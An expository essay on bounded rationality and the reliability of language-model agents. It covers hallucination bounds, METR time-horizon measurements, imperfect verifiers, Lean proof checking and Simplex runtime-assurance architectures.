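Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, state the problem in general terms. An ordinary agent looks for the policy π with the highest utility U(π). A metareasoning agent maximises U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate the policy. But finding the exact maximum of this new utility, U′(π), also takes resources, and U′ leaves out the penalty for them, C′(π). Adding a level to account for C′ leaves out yet another penalty, and so on without end. They conclude that metareasoning can be a useful technique but can't define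 rationality under limited resources.

Their alternative is an agent that doesn't know its own limits. It tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it, and then acts on what it has. To an observer, it looks as if it had deliberately balanced utility against the cost of thinking. They describe the result by assuming that the agent maximises

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability of choosing x before deliberation and P(x) the probability afterwards. The second sum measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from Q, and a larger α makes the penalty for moving smaller. If two routes have utilities 1 and 0 and the agent is equally likely to choose either at first, after deliberation it picks the better one 88 per cent of the time with α = 2, and almost always with a very large α. This assumes that α alone can represent every limit on the agent's thinking,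 and an engineer would still have to find its value.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress differently, by having the designer compare whole programs before the agent runs. If a program includes a rule for deciding when to stop, the program's value already reflects the time the rule takes. A crude rule is fine if every more accurate rule would take more time than its better decisions are worth. The definition doesn't count the work the designer does to find the program.

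### Simon's satisficing

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a simpler answer, an agent that *satisfices* by examining options one at a time and taking the first that reaches a preset "aspiration level". *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) recounts that Simon later distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of the procedure that produces it.

Suppose the garage owner wants to buy a van. Each van's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each inspection takes half a point off her final result.

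| Aspiration level | Average number of inspections | Average score of the van | Score minus inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 74 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | 49.5 |

A level of 90 is the best she can choose here. She can apply it by looking only at the van in front of her, whereas she would have to inspect every van on the market to know which is best. Ortega and colleagues point out that such a level also lets an agent check many options in parallel.

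Satisficing guarantees an acceptable option if there is one and the search reaches it. Whether that option is any good depends on the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers could calculate the best level for certain problems but kept the rest of the agent's design fixed. Bounded optimality lets the rest of the design vary too. For the garage owner, a program that filtered advertisements by mileage before inspecting anything might do better than satisficing at any aspiration level in the table.

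### Bounded inductive agents

Finding the best program for a machine may be too hard for a designer. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead define an agent that learns to choose well over an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. The agent also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

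The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In Savage's bet, for example, the agent chooses in each round between a sure payment x and the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. Following it always yields x, so the agent's estimate can be below x only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 in its tests, so it must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument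 works for any promise below 0.5. By the first condition, the agent has to earn what it estimates, so in almost all rounds it must take the payment when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5. It doesn't have to compute the digit beforehand to do this.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget that limits its bids. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays the reward it promised and receives the reward that follows. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance so that it can bid again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but it needs only slightly more.

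The theory also covers environments that react to the agent's own program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other, a contradiction. A bounded inductive agent finds that the second option gives 0 whenever it chooses that option, and learns to choose the first.

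Oesterheld and colleagues compare their approach with bounded optimality. They can give a general recipe for building their agents, while bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design. But their agents are guaranteed to behave reasonably only in the limit, a weakness shared by other kinds of eventual optimality. The agents also consider only the reward in the current round, so the criterion doesn't penalize a choice that ruins all later ones.

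### Finding, checking and trusting the best program

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that bounded optimality is the best of Russell's four frameworks, but accept that it is often difficult to attain. They report that Shlomo Zilberstein considers optimal metareasoning more promising. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve beyond very simple agents like their mail sorter.

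Checking a program is also difficult. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves negative results about certifying a program's score and extends them to agents that interact with an environment. These results apply to any score that depends only on what the program computes, such as its expected reward or its success rate on a benchmark. However, the score is computable if the number of steps is fixed, there are finitely many actions and observations, the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions, and the agent's computation per step is capped.

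A real machine has such a cap, so under these conditions a designer could in principle score every program and pick the best. For the 8-megabyte computer, the number of programs to score has 20 million digits. A claim of bounded optimality is therefore credible mainly when the designer has narrowed the choice to a small, well-understood family of programs, and then it means only that the chosen program is the best in that family.

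The three classes also describe guarantees about the answer itself, which bounded optimality doesn't provide. Held and Karp's method, for example, always finds the shortest route. A bounded-optimal planner is only guaranteed to do at least as well on average as any other program on the same machine, so its routes may be poor if the machine is slow.

Bounded optimality takes the machine as given, which matters most for safety. Suppose a delivery robot has a cheap chip, and the best program that fits on it misses one in fifty of the people who step into the robot's path. That program is bounded-optimal, even though the right decision may be to buy a better chip or keep the robot off the street. The standard also takes the designer's utility function as given, so the best program for a profit-maximising garage would still fit the cheap, dangerous part.

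Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the quality of an agent's decision may have to be judged relative to the information, time and resources it had at that moment. An agent could then fail to reach its goal and still have behaved correctly. Traditional software verification, by contrast, usually checks whether an output is correct and treats the resources needed to produce it as a separate matter.

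Bounded optimality is a fair standard for comparing two designs or investigating a failure, because it doesn't penalize a program for missing something it had no time to compute. It is a poor test of whether to deploy the delivery robot, whose program meets the standard simply by doing as well as its chip allowed. Foster therefore treats safety as a separate requirement. His "safety envelope" is a set of permitted states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goal and however little time it has to decide.

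## What language-model agents can and cannot promise

Training a language model is a search for a good program, similar to the search that bounded optimality requires. Developers keep the network's structure fixed and adjust its billions of numbers until it predicts text well. But nobody proves that the result is the best program the network could run, and the training score measures text prediction rather than the outcomes of an agent's actions. No one has shown that a language-model agent is bounded-optimal, always-optimal or eventually-optimal. It comes closest to the most-probably-correct designs, but has no proven bound on its error.

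### From token probabilities to actions

The network reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate routine called the sampler picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the network runs again. The sampler can always pick the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

An agent adds a loop around this process. When the generated text contains a request in a set format, for example to run a command or search the web, ordinary software carries it out and appends the result to the sequence. The network then continues from there. The loop does not require the agent to list the possible actions or calculate their expected utilities. The text may contain such a calculation, but only if the network and sampler happen to produce one.

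A sampler that always takes the most probable token can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model has to name the fault in the van with the soft brake pedal. For the first word, it assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "a" and 40 per cent to "worn". After "a", the next words are "leak" or "faulty sensor", with equal probability. After "worn", the next word is always "pads". The most probable answer is "worn pads", at 40 per cent, but the sampler starts with "a" and so gives an answer with a probability of only 30 per cent.

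A language model's most probable answer may not be the one most likely to be right. The model's probabilities reflect how often people write something, and a popular misconception may appear in more texts than its correction. A right answer can also rank below a wrong one because its probability is spread over many wordings.

Developers narrow this gap with further training, in which people or checking software score the model's answers and the developers make high-scoring answers more probable. These answers are right only as far as the scoring is reliable.

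Some theories of hallucination define it without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, and any false statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

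### Why training gives no bound on error

The depot's parcel rule had a PAC guarantee because every example came with the right answer and later parcels came from the same source. Language models meet neither condition. Most training text isn't labeled as true or false, and users' requests don't come from the same source as the text. An agent also changes its own input, since each action adds results to the sequence it has to continue.

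Engineers can still measure a finished model's error rate on a random sample of tasks and calculate how far the true rate might be from the measured one. This bound comes from the test, not the training, and applies only to tasks from the same source as the sample.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about training that sets a minimum on error but no maximum. It shows that a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, will make certain errors even if its training text contains none.

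Their proof compares writing statements with a yes-or-no test. Half the statements in the test are valid ones from the training source, and half are errors picked at random. The model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| valid statements, the result is

G ≥ 2C − |V|/|E| − δ

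G is the share of errors in what the model writes, and C is the share of wrong answers in the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share in the training source. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after this first stage of training.

The test can go wrong in two ways:

- The model may accept errors. Each one it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a share *a* of all errors, it also writes those errors with a total probability of at least *a*.
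- The model may reject valid statements. If these make up a share *r* of the training source, a calibrated model gives a total probability of about *r* to everything it rejects. Valid statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.

The model therefore writes errors at a rate of at least about *a* + *r*. Its error rate in the test is half that, (*a* + *r*)/2, because half the test statements are valid and half are errors.

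For example, each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a model misclassifies 10 per cent of statements about birthdays, its error rate when it writes birthdays will be at least 19.7 per cent minus δ.

Kalai and colleagues also rederive an earlier result, that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of all birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a statistical method I. J. Good published in 1953. If many types of marble have turned up only once in a sample from an urn, there are probably many more types that haven't turned up at all.

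Under the theorem, a model can still avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating error-free training text, but it would be useless as a general model of language. The more important limitation for users is that a minimum error rate doesn't limit how bad a model might be.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

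Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both answer 60 correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 10 of them right. B scores 70 points to A's 60, although B has given 30 wrong answers and A has given none.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure should then abstain, because answering would bring

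0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point

on average. At 90 per cent confidence the average is exactly zero, and at 95 per cent it is half a point. Under this rule A still scores 60, but B drops to 70 − 30 × 9 = −200. This is Chow's rule for abstaining, turned into a way of marking tests.

They want the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring because they think a few separate hallucination tests won't be enough while the best-known leaderboards reward guessing. The argument about incentives is convincing, but such scoring, like Chow's rule, helps only if the model's confidence matches its success rate.

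The rule also works better for questions than for actions. If an agent gives up after deleting half of a customer's files, the result may be worse than if it had finished the job or never started.

### Does more computing help?

Operators can give a model more computation by running it many times or letting it reason for longer. Either method would make the system eventually-optimal if its answers were guaranteed to approach the best one.

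Repeated runs have a weak guarantee of this kind. If the sampler can draw every token, every answer of finite length has some chance of appearing, so the best answer will eventually turn up, as it does with random restarts. If that chance is one in a million per run, the operator needs about 690,000 runs to have an even chance of seeing it. Many samplers exclude the least probable tokens to avoid nonsense, which can make some answers impossible. The operator also needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as software that checks it.

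METR, which measures what AI agents can do, normally runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a perfect checker picked the best of the runs, the agent would solve about two thirds of these tasks, compared with roughly half in a single run.

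With more runs, an agent might succeed at some of the tasks it always failed. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success on a task will fail six times in a row 53 per cent of the time, so six failures don't show that it can't do the task.

Runs of the same task agree more often than they would if they were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs of a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected under independence. This limits majority voting, which can correct occasional errors but not a failure that recurs in every run.

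Kalai and colleagues found a simple case of such a failure. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so a vote over those trials would also have been wrong.

Longer reasoning works differently, because the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stay highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as their reasoning gets longer. The study also used five main tasks, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, designed to find conditions under which accuracy falls. A trend counted as falling only if accuracy changed by more than 2 per cent and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

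By this measure, some models got worse on some tasks as they reasoned for longer. The researchers chose the tasks to bring out this effect, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. There was little of this effect on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, which suggests the two problems have different causes.

Training can change how a model responds to extra reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without special training, accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning got longer. With standard training by trial and error, accuracy fluctuated without clear benefit. When training also rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose to 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overlong reasoning raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, reached with only about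 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

A language model that reasons in text usually has no reliable way to compare a new answer with an earlier one, so it can't reliably keep its best result as some anytime algorithms do. Each new token depends on everything written before it, so an early slip or an irrelevant detail can spoil an answer that would have been right if the model had stopped sooner. The model's maximum text length also limits how long it can reason. Longer reasoning often helps, but there is no general proof that the answers will approach the best one.

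### Success rates on long tasks

An agent that answers single questions well may still fail at a job with hundreds of steps. METR measures this with time horizons. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

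In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and about 3 hours at 80 per cent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on technology writer Ramez Naam's site, gives the 80 per cent figure as 4 hours.

METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks the agent can solve and harder ones it can't to estimate a horizon, and it is running out of the harder ones. The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

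Errors in the human times add uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 3 hours could then be from about 1.3 to 6.9 hours. The doubling rate is much more certain, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

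### Ord's constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. Suppose a long task consists of many small steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, with length measured by how long a human would take. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

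The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and it determines all the other horizons. For a required success rate *p*,

horizon at *p* = (50 per cent horizon) × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5)

The length of task an agent can handle with 80 per cent reliability is 0.322 times its half-life, or about one third. At 90 per cent it is about one seventh, and at 99 per cent about one seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours could handle tasks of about 5 hours with 80 per cent reliability, but only 14 minutes with 99 per cent.

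We can compare the prediction for 80 per cent with METR's measurements. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, come from Ord's paper. Those for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post reporting METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Ratio | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
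| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours | At most 0.19 | At least 5.2 hours |

Ord considered the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error, but all three measured values are below the prediction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the horizons, found a similar shortfall across models. Their 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, whereas the constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

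GPT-5's figures come from METR's original set of tasks. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, had changed his mind. The Weibull curve gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as

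S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here λ sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, and most values were around 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37.

With a lower *k*, an agent does better on tasks longer than its 50 per cent horizon and worse on shorter ones. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours, the two versions give:

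| Required success | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80 per cent horizon of 3 or 4 hours lies between the two curves' predictions. We can't tell from this which curve is better, because the 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours is only a lower limit, and a longer one would raise every number in the table.

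Zhao argues that such curves can't show how the failure rate changes during a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 per cent chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It succeeds on 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41 per cent of two-hour tasks, although a single constant rate would predict 25 per cent for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall with time even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

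Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task have a (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41 per cent chance of both succeeding, the same as the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal for any mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. If the failure rate fell during a task, the second hour would be easier than the first, so one success on a two-hour task would be more likely than two successes on the same one-hour task.

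Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found the opposite for the five frontier models in the original release. Two successes on one task were more likely than one success on a task twice as long, which counts against a falling failure rate. Zhao also cites a finding that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50 per cent horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, compared with the factor of 4 expected under constant failure rates.

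These results assume that runs of the same task are independent apart from the task's difficulty, that short and long tasks have the same mixture of difficulty, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm these assumptions, though Zhao compared runs from different batches to reduce the risk that a shared technical fault made runs agree. For METR's newer task set, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao notes that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty, and that only experiments with shorter and longer versions of the same task could distinguish this from a rising failure rate.

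Human time seems to be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The ratio between two horizons is also harder to interpret when one of them falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, as GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes does.

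### Reliability at 99 per cent

Many jobs need a success rate of 99 per cent or more, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level. It says that doing so would take many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time on one kind of task, the agent must complete 299 independent tasks of that kind without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The data Fithian analysed contain 228 tasks across all lengths.

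Extrapolating from the measured success rates doesn't solve this. Hamilton found that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. But the two differ widely at high success rates, and the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent horizon only one twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published on the AI critic Gary Marcus's Substack after METR's May 2026 update, objects that a graph based on only 50 per cent success does not measure reliable performance. METR replies to this general concern by noting that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend. In its 2025 paper, the doubling times were 207 and 204 days. This is a reasonable argument about the speed of progress, but the objection is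 right about current reliability, which an operator who needs 99 per cent success today has to know.

### Work outside the test suite

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Agents do worse in messier conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their staff's use of AI. Agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported, because the essay adjusts it for unclear requests and faulty tools.

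The essay compares these figures with METR-style horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability. The estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the difference arises because METR's human testers are new to each problem, while a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, a gap of three to four times remains. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates are extrapolations, not METR measurements of these models.

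On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

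Developers can train models by trial and error where software can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding. For a task such as choosing a new research direction, success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. This makes it harder to train an agent to do the task well and to measure how often it fails.

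## Combining designs to get usable safety guarantees

Software that checks results can help to train a model, and it can also filter the model's answers so that the user receives only those the software accepts. If the software never accepts a wrong answer, every answer the user receives is right, even if the model is wrong nine times out of ten. A system can therefore have a stronger guarantee than its least reliable part.

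### A proposer and an exact checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician states a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

This combination guarantees that an accepted proof establishes the theorem as stated, but the model may never find a proof. A rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, since another proof might work.

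On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The release includes Lean versions of many proofs, and OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. About 42 per cent of the main results had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The count in that title is 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

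A result without a Lean version is the output of a most-probably-correct design, and readers have to find its errors themselves, which can be hard. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the first round of First Proof, a test of AI models on research mathematics. Together the models solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", and in some of it the crucial mistake was hidden in a tedious calculation.

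Mathematicians can also check a Lean proof without using the model or trusting the company's account of how the model found it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

The weak point is the formal statement. Suppose a depot wants a program that sorts parcels by weight, and its engineers ask for a proof that "each parcel in the output is at least as heavy as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, so the kernel will accept the proof. The engineers forgot to require that the output contain the same parcels as the input. The kernel cannot detect this mistake, just as an always-optimal design cannot detect that its objective is wrong. Lean also lets an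 author mark a missing step with the word "sorry". Lean gives a warning but allows later proofs to use the unproved result, so users have to look for such gaps.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers are less reliable than Lean's kernel. Programmers check code with a limited set of tests, and many companies use one language model to judge another. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are right and *f* the share of wrong proposals that pass. If every right proposal passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

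*f*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If 30 per cent of proposals are right, then out of 1,000 proposals it accepts 300 right ones and 7 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 2 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose the same checker is used on much harder questions, where only 0.1 per cent of proposals are right. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so about 91 per cent of accepted answers are wrong.

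| Proposals that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong, one checker | Accepted answers that are wrong, two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

The last column assumes that the two checkers make mistakes independently, so only 1 wrong answer in 10,000 passes both. If they tend to miss the same errors and 1 wrong answer in 200 passes both, the figure in the bottom row rises from 9 per cent to 83 per cent.

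Repeating the attempt until an answer passes does not remove the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect checker limits accuracy however much computing is used, because a wrong answer is as likely to pass on the thousandth attempt as on the first. The paper also reports that the best number of attempts was often below 10.

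More attempts can do harm. Suppose a model faces 100 programming tasks. On 50 of them, each attempt has an even chance of being right, and the model cannot solve the other 50. One per cent of wrong programs pass the tests. With up to 10 attempts per task, the system delivers about 49 right programs and 5 wrong ones. With up to 100, it still delivers about 49 right programs, but also 32 wrong ones. The model usually solves the first 50 tasks within a few attempts, so nearly all later attempts go to tasks on which only a wrong program can pass. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is six attempts.

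The value of *f* can also change when the model does. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. An operator who changes models should therefore measure the checker's error rate again, as the paper recommends. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models can't catch up with a sufficiently strong one by resampling. Both findings can hold because a strong model may make so few mistakes that fewer wrong answers pass overall. Suppose a weak model is right 20 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of its wrong answers pass. About 17 per cent of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent of the strong model's.

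Adding more language models as judges can make their verdict less reliable. If each model is more likely than not to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, a majority of them will accept it even more often, just as extra votes make a system less accurate when its runs are usually wrong.

Many automatic tests in mathematics check only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning passes if it reaches the right number. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scores from such tests with manual checks. Sampling more solutions did not remove the gap between the two, and faulty solutions passed more often on harder benchmarks. This may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but it matters to someone who wants to reuse the method.

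### Runtime assurance

Because a robot can't wait for a proof of its whole plan before every movement, engineers can let an unverified controller drive and have a simpler, verified one take over when the robot comes close to danger. They call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller that may be slower or clumsier, and a decision module that switches between them.

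Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot near an open loading dock. The robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, and its brakes can stop it from that speed within 1 metre. The system repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. The neural network proposes a movement.
2. The decision module measures the distance to the edge.
3. If the distance is at least 1.2 metres, the robot carries out the network's proposal.
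4. If it is less, a simple program applies the brakes.

The robot can travel at most 0.2 metres between two checks. If it is at least 1.2 metres from the edge at one check, it will be at least 1 metre away at the next, which leaves enough room to stop. A robot that starts far enough from the edge will therefore never go over it. The proof doesn't depend on how the neural network behaves, so the guarantee holds even if the network proposes driving off the dock at every step.

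It does use facts about the brakes. If water on the floor halves their force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and will go over the edge at more than 1.2 metres per second. The decision module also has to measure the distance correctly, which a dirty sensor could prevent.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version for aircraft called Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground. The unverified controller can be a human pilot. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

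For many machines, nobody can verify a backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The system always keeps a backup plan that it has already checked. Before it carries out a new command, the backup controller produces a plan that starts from the state the command would lead to, and the system checks that plan. If the new plan is safe, the system carries out the command and replaces the old plan with the new one. If not, it follows the old plan. A faulty backup controller can then make the machine overcautious but not unsafe, as long as the checks use a correct model of the machine.

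In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof covers only the simulated aircraft, and extending it to a real aircraft would require evidence that the aircraft behaves like the model used in the simulation.

A system that switches to its backup too readily may be safe but useless. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the backup stays in control once it has taken over. Their version returns control to the neural network when that is safe, and retrains the network during operation so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions. They tested it on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. The warehouse robot could back away from the dock edge and return control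 to the network at 2 metres. If it returned control at 1.2 metres, it might switch back and forth many times a minute.

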